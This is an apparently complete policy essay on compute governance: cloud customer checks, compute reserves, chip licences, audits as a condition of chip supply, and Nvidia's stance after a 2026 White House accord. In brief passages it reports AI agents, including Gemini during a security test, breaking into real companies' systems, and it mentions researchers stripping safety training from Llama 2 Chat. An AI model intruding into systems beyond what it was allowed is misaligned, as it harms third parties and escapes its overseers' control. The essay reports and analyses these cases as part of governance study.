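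Checking for shared owners would fail if the developer used ten shell companies, each with a different nominal owner. Providers would then have to look for shared funding, logins from the same addresses or heavy data traffic among the ten sites.

Sharing records also raises a competition problem, since cloud companies would be telling rivals about their customers. American antitrust agencies said in 2014 that a well-designed exchange of cyber-threat information was unlikely to break antitrust law. A customer's orders are more commercially sensitive than a description of a computer virus, so Egan and Heim want official guidance or legislation first.

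Heim and colleagues reply that structuring becomes impractical for the models that matter most. A new generation of models usually needs about ten times as much computation as the last. If the threshold is set just above the computation used for current models, a developer would need more than ten providers to hide a next-generation run, with each supplying just under the threshold. This argument is persuasive for a run of 10^27 FLOP, but a developer could hide a run of 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP with only two providers.

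Technical progress could also make it easier to spread a training run over many sites. In 2023, Google DeepMind published a training method called DiLoCo, which let eight groups of chips communicate about 500 times less than usual with no loss of quality. The test used models far smaller than frontier models, so it did not show that ten distant data centres could train a frontier model this way.

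The November 2026 export rule deals with structuring by limiting capacity instead of total use. Each of the ten accounts would exceed the rule's limit of about 758 H100s. According to Katten, the rule also adds up capacity across data centres that share work, even if their only link is digital. But a limit that low would be a heavy burden if governments applied it to every customer, not just those tied to restricted countries.

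### Developers that own their chips

Google, Meta and xAI rely mainly on chips that they or their parent companies own. Epoch AI estimates that at the end of 2025 these three had just over half of the computing power that the five largest developers used. Checks on rentals would miss most of the three companies' computing power.

Egan and Heim's proposal could also cover computing that a company uses itself, and Heim and colleagues say that no developer should escape the checks by calling its use internal. But a company that reports on its own AI laboratory has a reason to hide bad news. Heim and colleagues therefore suggest government inspections and rewards for whistleblowers. They also mention a registry of chip sales and transfers, which would show who owns enough chips for a large training run.

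These measures could work, but they amount to regulating the developer directly. The main attraction of the cloud scheme is that officials can check what the developer tells them against a separate company's records, and here there is no separate company.

### Efficiency gains and old thresholds

A compute threshold is a proxy for what a model can do, and the relationship between the two changes as training methods improve. If better methods halved the computation needed for a given capability each year, a model that takes 10^26 FLOP to train today would take 1.25 × 10^25 in three years, far below a threshold set at today's level.

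Egan and Heim propose reviewing the threshold regularly. The drawback of lowering it is that many more companies could afford a run that reaches it. A run of 1.25 × 10^25 FLOP would cost only about $28 million at the B300 price above. There may also be reasons to raise the threshold, since developers keep training larger models, so a fixed threshold covers more of them each year, and society may learn to manage risks that seem serious now.

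Heim and colleagues would add other signs of risk, such as training on biological sequence data. A cloud provider cannot see what data a customer uses, so it would have to rely on what the customer reports until technical methods for verifying this improve. The number of chip-hours is a cruder measure, but a customer cannot easily falsify it.

### Privacy and trade secrets

The basic scheme requires the customer's identity, the type and number of chips, and the hours of use, most of which the provider already has. The provider does not have to read the customer's code or data. Chips can also run in a mode that prevents the provider from seeing the work. Heim and colleagues hope that customers will eventually use this mode to prove facts about a model, such as whether it passed a safety test, without revealing anything else. As of 2024, nobody had fully tested such methods in commercial use.

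Even basic records can be sensitive. The size and date of a large order may reveal when a developer's next model is due. Heim and colleagues point out that European privacy law protects people more than companies, but the checks Egan and Heim list include the home addresses and birth dates of owners and senior staff. A European developer would have reason to worry about a US agency holding these details, because European courts have twice struck down agreements on sending personal data to the United States.

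Heim and colleagues suggest that an American provider could report an allied country's developers to that country's own government. The two governments would then decide what information to exchange. This would reduce the privacy problem, but the ally would have to set up its own scheme.

### Small providers and providers that are also rivals

Egan and Heim expected the costs of customer checks to fall on a few companies that could easily pay, naming Microsoft, Google, Amazon, Oracle and Nvidia. But by 2026, neoclouds were renting out large clusters too. A compliance team that costs $5 million a year would take 0.05% of revenue at a provider that earns $10 billion, but 5% at one that earns $100 million. Microsoft, which publicly supported customer checks in 2023, could bear such a fixed cost more easily than its smaller competitors.

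The proposed US rule would reduce the burden on American resellers by letting them adopt the checking programme of the cloud company whose service they resell. Many neoclouds could not use this option because they own their chips. A government could instead run the ownership checks itself and share the results with every provider. This would cost taxpayers more but spare small firms from building their own systems.

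The conflict of interest is harder to remove. Anthropic rents from Google, Amazon and SpaceX, all of which develop competing models. They already know how many chips Anthropic rents from them, and under Egan and Heim's scheme they would also learn what its orders are for and where its money comes from. They could also use an unfinished check as an excuse to delay those orders.

Heim and colleagues propose outside scrutiny where developers and providers have close ties, and possibly limits on such partnerships. They also want any licensing system to include an appeals process. As a further safeguard, customers could send their sensitive answers to a government office, so that the provider reports only chip-hours and acts on the office's decision.

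Heim and colleagues also suggest that providers could write safety conditions into their terms of service and enforce them without waiting for a law. A careful provider might do this well, but a developer cut off under such terms would have only its contract to rely on, and the provider could be its competitor. Cloud companies would then exercise the kind of unaccountable control that critics attribute to Nvidia.

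### What banks' experience suggests

Banks have had to check customers and report suspicious payments for decades, so their record is the best available guide for customer checks by cloud providers. It shows that rules achieve little without penalties. According to Egan and Heim, American regulators did not enforce the Bank Secrecy Act's reporting duties between 1972 and 1985, and few banks complied. Reports rose sharply after a $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston in 1985.

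Banks had to report transactions of more than $10,000 in a day, so people who wanted to avoid attention divided their money among several accounts or days. Congress eventually made this practice, called structuring, a crime in itself. A cloud law would probably need the same provision, since without it a developer may break no rule by dividing its computing among accounts that each stay below the limit.

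The checks are expensive. Egan and Heim cite an estimate that financial institutions spent $40.7 billion preventing financial crime in the United States in 2022, and $274.1 billion worldwide. The US agency in charge, the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network, had a budget of $229 million for 2024, so private companies paid nearly all the cost.

It is uncertain how much crime this prevents. The UN Office on Drugs and Crime estimated in 2011 that authorities seize well under 1% of the criminal money that passes through the financial system. That figure leaves out crimes that people abandoned for fear of being caught, but it gives little reason to expect identity checks to stop determined, well-funded customers.

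Checking customers would be easier for cloud providers than for banks in one way, because only a few dozen companies might rent enough chips to cross a frontier threshold, while banks must watch millions of people. Officials could therefore investigate each company thoroughly. But missing one customer could do more harm than missing one money launderer among thousands, because that customer may have trained the only dangerous model of the year.

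Banks also have international support that cloud providers lack. The Financial Action Task Force, founded in 1989, sets common standards and names countries that fail to meet them, and 166 national agencies share financial intelligence through the Egmont Group. Without similar cooperation, a customer that fails a check in one country could rent computing power in another.

Both systems depend on knowing who really owns a company. Egan and Heim expected help from a US rule, due to take effect in January 2024, that required companies to report their owners to the Treasury. But in March 2025 the Treasury exempted companies formed in the United States. A developer using ten American shell companies would therefore not have to report who really owns them, and a cloud provider would have to find the connection itself.

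## Proposals to make chip supply depend on safety

A customer check establishes who a buyer is, who owns it and whether the law allows the sale. Some proposals would go further and make a developer's access to computing power depend on how safely it builds its models. Safety is much harder to judge, partly because the model often doesn't exist yet when the developer orders the chips.

Even the best-known buyers can have safety problems that an identity check would miss. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have disclosed incidents in which AI agents hacked into other companies' systems. The Free Press Journal's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang Rejects AI Slowdown* reports that Google confirmed its Gemini model had got into the systems of three real companies during a security test. Google said the model stopped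 each time it recognised that the systems were real. A seller worried about such incidents would need to know how each developer tests its models and how the developer responds when a test goes wrong.

### Using computing power to steer AI

In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) describe ways to influence which AI systems get built, when, and by whom. They use "allocation" to mean a deliberate policy, usually a government's, of giving some projects more computing power and others less. They offer their ideas as sketches and disagree among themselves about which are desirable.

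One idea is for a government to subsidise computing for projects that defend against cyberattacks or new diseases, so that the defences are ready before more dangerous AI becomes widely available. The government would not have to decide that any particular developer was unsafe. In a shortage, though, setting chips aside for defence would leave fewer for other customers.

Other proposals would change the overall pace of AI development. The simplest is a quota on the AI chips that manufacturers may produce each year. Sastry and colleagues expect a quota to discourage investment in new factories and raise prices, which would hurt buyers who can barely afford chips now. A quota would also give the government no say over who gets the chips, except by pricing some buyers out.

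Under a "compute reserve", one or more governments would buy most or all of the most advanced AI chips at market value, then resell them or rent them out at a pace they considered safe. In one example, the reserve would review the evidence every six months. If it judged that AI was advancing too fast, it could give customers half of what they ordered and keep the rest for at least another six months. The reserve could also refuse to supply large numbers of chips to buyers it had not vetted.

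A reserve would be very expensive. Nvidia's data-centre sales were $107.6 billion in the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026. At that rate, holding back half of six months' sales would tie up about $108 billion in chips, which would lose value as newer ones appeared. Renting the chips out for less risky work could recover some of the cost. Sastry and colleagues also warn that societies rarely trust officials with the power to set the pace of a whole technical field.

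Governments could also use access to computing power to enforce rules. A developer planning to release a large model might have to submit audit results before a cloud provider supplied the computing it needed. Sastry and colleagues would prefer a regulator to set the terms and the provider to carry them out. They don't want the provider to decide who qualifies, because it makes money by granting access.

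A more speculative method would give each chip a digital licence that a regulator renewed from time to time. If the licence expired, the chip would slow down or stop. The chip's maker could administer the licences. Unlike a delayed order, this would affect chips that a developer already has. But attackers might use the same mechanism to shut down data centres, so Sastry and colleagues think it may be justified only if the expected harm from AI is extremely high.

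### Guardrails against abuse

Because these powers could do serious damage in the wrong hands, Sastry and colleagues recommend five limits on their use:

- Leave out small-scale computing and chips that are not meant for AI. They estimate that fewer than one in 400,000 of the chips made in 2022 were high-end AI chips for data centres.
- Collect as little private and commercial information as possible.
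- Control access to computing only where it would be too late to act after the harm, as with a catastrophe that no company could pay for.
- Review thresholds and lists of controlled chips at least once a year.
- Write limits and procedures into law, such as public comment on draft rules, protection for whistleblowers, internal inspectors, public reports and a right to go to court.

Exempting small-scale computing protects ordinary users but leaves some dangers unaddressed. A specialised biological model can need far less computation than a frontier model. Researchers also used one GPU and $200 to remove the safety training from Llama 2 Chat, which Meta had released publicly, so conditions on large chip orders would not have stopped them.

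A vendor such as Nvidia could adopt some of these limits on its own by publishing its criteria, reviewing them every year and accepting independent arbitration of disputes. It could not give itself legal authority or appoint a public inspector to oversee its decisions.

### Who would set the condition

Some proposals from 2025 would have governments control computing power directly. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) proposes that countries build an "off switch", the technical, legal and institutional means to halt dangerous AI development everywhere. This would include controls on specialised chips. Barnett and Scher write for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that expects advanced AI to cause human extinction unless the world changes course. Their paper is a research agenda of about 400 open questions, including how governments would monitor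 the chips.

A milder idea, which Ball cites from a 2025 Institute for Progress playbook, would relax federal permit rules for large data centres that meet strict cybersecurity requirements. The condition would apply to the building rather than the chips, but a developer can't use the chips without a building. Officials already decide on permits, so the government would not need a new power over chip sales.

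In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on developers to slow the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work could keep up. According to Tiền Phong's *CEO Nvidia bật loa ngoài cho hàng trăm người nghe cuộc gọi*, he proposed placing independent evaluators inside AI companies, agreeing on safety standards across the industry and seeking international cooperation. The evaluators would check whether a company kept its safety commitments and would report incidents. As reported, the proposal would not take chips away from companies that failed, but the evaluators could produce the kind of evidence needed to make chip supply depend on safety.

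| Proposal | Who sets the condition | Who checks | What a developer could do about a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audit before cloud access (Sastry and colleagues) | Regulator | Auditor, with the cloud provider controlling access | Go to court, if the guardrails apply |
| Compute reserve (Sastry and colleagues) | One or more governments | The reserve, at regular reviews | Go to court, if the guardrails apply |
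| International halt (Barnett and Scher) | Governments, by agreement | Governments, by methods still under study | Not settled |
| Evaluators inside companies (Amodei) | Developers, through commitments and shared standards | Independent evaluators | No chips at stake |
| Private certification (Ball) | Private body licensed by government | The same body, once a year | Move to another licensed body |

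None of these proposals would have Nvidia judge its customers' safety. Sastry and colleagues come closest when they remark that chip makers could use on-chip controls to enforce their own terms of service. In their main version of the idea, a regulator grants the licences and the vendor only administers them.

### If a vendor delayed a developer that failed an audit

Suppose a developer plans the same training run as in the earlier example, 5 × 10^26 FLOP, which takes 145,000 H100s about 100 days. It has 45,000 of these chips and has ordered the other 100,000 from Nvidia. Then an outside auditor finds that the developer can't reliably stop its AI agents from breaking into other companies' computers. Nvidia postpones the delivery by 180 days.

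Nvidia would first need to see the audit. A developer would have little reason to volunteer a bad result, so Nvidia would have to make disclosure a term of the sale. Without a term that also allowed a delay, postponing an order it had already accepted might be a breach of contract. Nvidia would then need to know:

- what standard the auditor used, and whether other developers had to meet it
- whether the problem affected the planned model or only an older one
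- who paid the auditor, and whether the auditor had ties to a competitor
- what the developer had fixed since the audit.

Whether a delay would help also depends on the problem. If the auditor found that thieves could easily steal the developer's models, a delay would not protect its existing models. If the agents were hard to control, the developer might need more computing power to find out why. Ball notes that most safety work at the frontier requires technical research and a share of a limited computing budget. A delay could therefore slow work on fixing the problem as well as on the next model. Nvidia could release some chips for safety research, but it could not easily tell how the developer used them.

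How much time the developer lost would depend on what it did in the meantime:

| Developer's response | Run finishes after | Time lost |
|---|---|---|
| Waits for the new chips before starting | 280 days | 180 days |
| Starts with its 45,000 chips and adds the others when they arrive | 224 days | 124 days |
| Also rents the equivalent of 50,000 H100s from the start | 152 days | 52 days |

These figures assume that the developer can combine all the chips efficiently and add more partway through, so the real delays would probably be longer. Renting would cost about $580 million at the late November price of Nvidia's B300. A rich developer could therefore pay to avoid most of the delay, while a startup with the same audit result would face nearly all of it.

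If a developer rented all its computing power, Nvidia could withhold chips only from the developer's cloud provider, which would also hurt tenants that had passed their audits.

The postponed chips would go to someone else. In 180 days, 100,000 H100s could complete the example run and almost a quarter of another. If the next customer was a competitor with weaker safety practices, the delay could leave the public worse off. Nvidia would have to compare the two developers, which it could do only if both had been through a similar audit.

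If Nvidia acted only on the audits it happened to see, developers that allowed audits would be at a disadvantage to those that refused, because a developer that isn't audited can't fail. Nvidia could instead require an audit from everyone who ordered more than a certain number of chips. Developers would then look for lenient auditors, and Nvidia would have to decide which auditors to accept, which would mean doing much of a regulator's work.

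### Whether a vendor is fit to judge its customers

No one elected or appointed Nvidia to decide which AI systems are safe enough to build. Sastry and colleagues raise a similar problem about AI companies, whose largest projects may come to involve private decisions that affect all of humanity. Nvidia already chooses among its customers by moving those with unfinished buildings down the queue, and ignoring safety is also a choice, as a defender of safety conditions could point out. But being able to tell whether a building has power doesn't qualify Nvidia to judge whether an AI model is safe. It would have a much better claim to legitimacy if it were carrying out a public body's decision.

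Nvidia knows a lot about AI from training its own models, but judging whether someone else's model could help a criminal make a biological weapon requires different knowledge. Relying on outside auditors would solve part of this problem. Nvidia would still have to interpret their findings and decide how long a delay each one deserved, unless someone else had set a scale in advance.

Nvidia has also invested in some of the companies it would judge, including OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. Delaying OpenAI's chips could reduce the value of Nvidia's investment, while delaying a competitor's could increase it. Sastry and colleagues worry that cloud providers would be too lenient because they earn money from every customer. In a shortage, when a delay costs Nvidia little, Nvidia might instead be strict mainly with companies it hadn't invested in. Once chips were plentiful, it would have a reason to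 relax its standards for everyone.

Nvidia could reduce this conflict of interest by applying a fixed rule and leaving the judgement to people with no stake in the result. Ball suggests similar safeguards for private certifiers, such as requiring staff to sell their shares in AI companies and keeping recent industry employees off the board. Nvidia could sell its shares in AI developers, but it would still earn its money by selling them chips.

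A vendor that could delay chips for safety reasons could also use that power against a developer that had criticised the vendor or that a government disliked. In 2024, Sastry and colleagues saw no sign that companies providing computing power were using it for political or ideological ends, but thought they might in future. They compared this with social media companies' control over what people can say on their platforms.

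People who expect a catastrophe may think the risk of abuse is worth taking. If a developer is about to build something that could kill millions of people, stopping it may matter more than who stops it. Yet Barnett and Scher, who are about as worried as anyone, would give this power to governments acting together. Nvidia is also poorly placed to stop a developer in an emergency, since it can withhold only chips it hasn't delivered, and the most dangerous developer is likely to have plenty already.

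If Nvidia alone refused to sell, the developer could turn to AMD, Google or Amazon. If the chip companies agreed to refuse together, they would risk breaking competition law, which usually treats a joint boycott more harshly than one company's refusal to sell. Ball points out that AI developers face antitrust risk even when they share safety information directly, so he thinks they need a neutral third party. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, already serves as one. But jointly refusing a customer goes much further than sharing information, so chip companies would probably want a law that clearly allowed it.

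The last difficulty is that developers who fear losing their supply have more reason to design their own chips. Ball believes that American export controls led China to redouble its investment in chipmaking, and that chip controls will stop working as a tool of foreign policy once China has an alternative. Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* that Anthropic was hiring a chip design team in August 2026. No known safety condition was threatening its supply at the time. Price and scarcity already give developers enough reason to design chips, so a narrow condition might add little. Still, a rule that only Nvidia applied would favour developers with other sources of chips. A law that applied to every chip seller would stop developers from avoiding the rule by switching sellers, at least within the country.

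### Certification under Ball's framework

The voluntary scheme that Ball proposes has five parts:

1. A legislature sets up a commission to license private bodies that have technical expertise and are independent of the AI industry.
2. A developer can choose to join one of these bodies, which publishes safety and security standards and audits the developer every year.
3. In return, people harmed when a customer misuses the developer's model can't sue the developer for damages under tort law, the law of civil wrongs.
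4. The developer loses this protection if it breaks the standards, or if it was reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent.
5. The commission regularly audits the private bodies and can take away the licence of one that neglects its work.

Ball wants several certifiers to compete, so that they can try different methods and keep costs down. Competition could also lead developers to choose the most lenient certifier. To discourage this, developers would lose their legal protection if their certifier lost its licence. If Company A and Company B both chose the same lax certifier and B's model did serious damage, A could lose its protection too.

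A developer that failed an audit under this system would still get its chips and could train its next model. Wrongly failing a developer would therefore do less harm than if chips depended on the audit, because the developer could keep working while it looked for another certifier. But the penalty is only as strong as the developer's fear of lawsuits. It might not deter a company with little money to lose, or one whose model could do more damage than any company could pay for.

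Ball's framework also includes a public body that can investigate the certifier and remove it, a check that would be missing if Nvidia relied on its own judgement. He doubts that a government agency could do the certifying itself, because he expects it to be slow to adopt new technology and short of money. He gives the Bureau of Industry and Security as an example of an underfunded agency.

He rejects controls on computing power as a way to govern AI within the United States. He argues that denying computing to the domestic economy would make no sense, and that monitoring built into chips would create a security weakness and could drive some users underground. These are good arguments against broad limits and surveillance, but they are weaker against delaying one very large order from a developer that had failed an audit, which would require neither.

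The two approaches could work together. A law could require a certificate from a licensed body before a vendor filled an order for, say, 50,000 chips. Nvidia would then only have to check a document, not assess the model. But certification would no longer be voluntary for most frontier developers. Ball's group penalty would also become much harsher, since Company A could lose its chip supply because of Company B's failure. The scheme would need to give Company A time to find a new certifier before its deliveries stopped.

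### The White House accord and Nvidia's position

On 29 September 2026, Jensen Huang signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence for Nvidia, along with President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI and xAI. According to IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord*, the accord commits each company to control and monitor the risks of its models, have an internal team test those controls, bring in an outside auditor, and appoint an independent board committee to receive the results.

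The commitments in the published accounts do not mention chip sales. They are for companies that develop and deploy frontier models, so they would apply to Nvidia's work on its own models but not to its choice of customers. The auditors would report to the board of the company they audit, and the accounts describe no requirement for the board to share the results with a chip supplier.

The accord would also be a weak basis for controlling chip supply. It is not legally enforceable, and Trump called it nonbinding, according to Hindustan Times' *Nvidia's Jensen Huang calls data centers 'superintelligence factories'*. AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, attended the event but did not sign. Microsoft's Satya Nadella and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, did not sign either. If the signatories later agreed to supply only developers that passed an audit, AMD and Amazon could still sell or rent chips to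 those that failed. The signatories did promise to meet regularly to agree on standards, and the text says its commitments might one day become law.

Nvidia had also attended a White House meeting in early August about rules for frontier models. Nolan reports that the government kept its rulebook private, which displeased smaller AI companies. If chip sales depended on private rules like these, a small developer might not know what it had to do to get chips, and couldn't show that a refusal was a mistake.

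Huang has put the responsibility for slowing down on AI developers. At a conference on 14 September, he said they could slow or pause their own work if they felt they were losing control of it, and need not wait for the government, Tiền Phong reports. He had given similar advice in August, according to Dina's *Huang said pace yourselves in August. Now he says 0%* (2026). During the September conference, Trump phoned him and objected to calls for slowing AI down. Huang put the call on speaker, told the president he was right and said that they would not let it happen.

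Later that week, in an interview in CBS News' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang calls for AI to be developed* (2026), Huang said that the United States should go "as fast as we can, irrespective of anybody else", and put the risk of AI ending the world by 2030 at zero. Dina thinks his position has hardened since August. The statements are compatible, though, since a developer could lose control of a system without coming close to ending the world.

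Huang also said that Nvidia would never ship a product before it was ready or deliver anything unsafe, according to The Free Press Journal. That promise covered Nvidia's own products, but a customer could still use a chip that works as designed to train a dangerous model.

Huang did not offer in any of these remarks to withhold chips from a developer that had lost control of its systems. Nvidia earns more when developers build more data centres, and Huang sees no risk of the worst outcome, so the company is unlikely to restrict sales on safety grounds voluntarily. If chip supply ever comes to depend on safety, a government will probably have to impose the condition.
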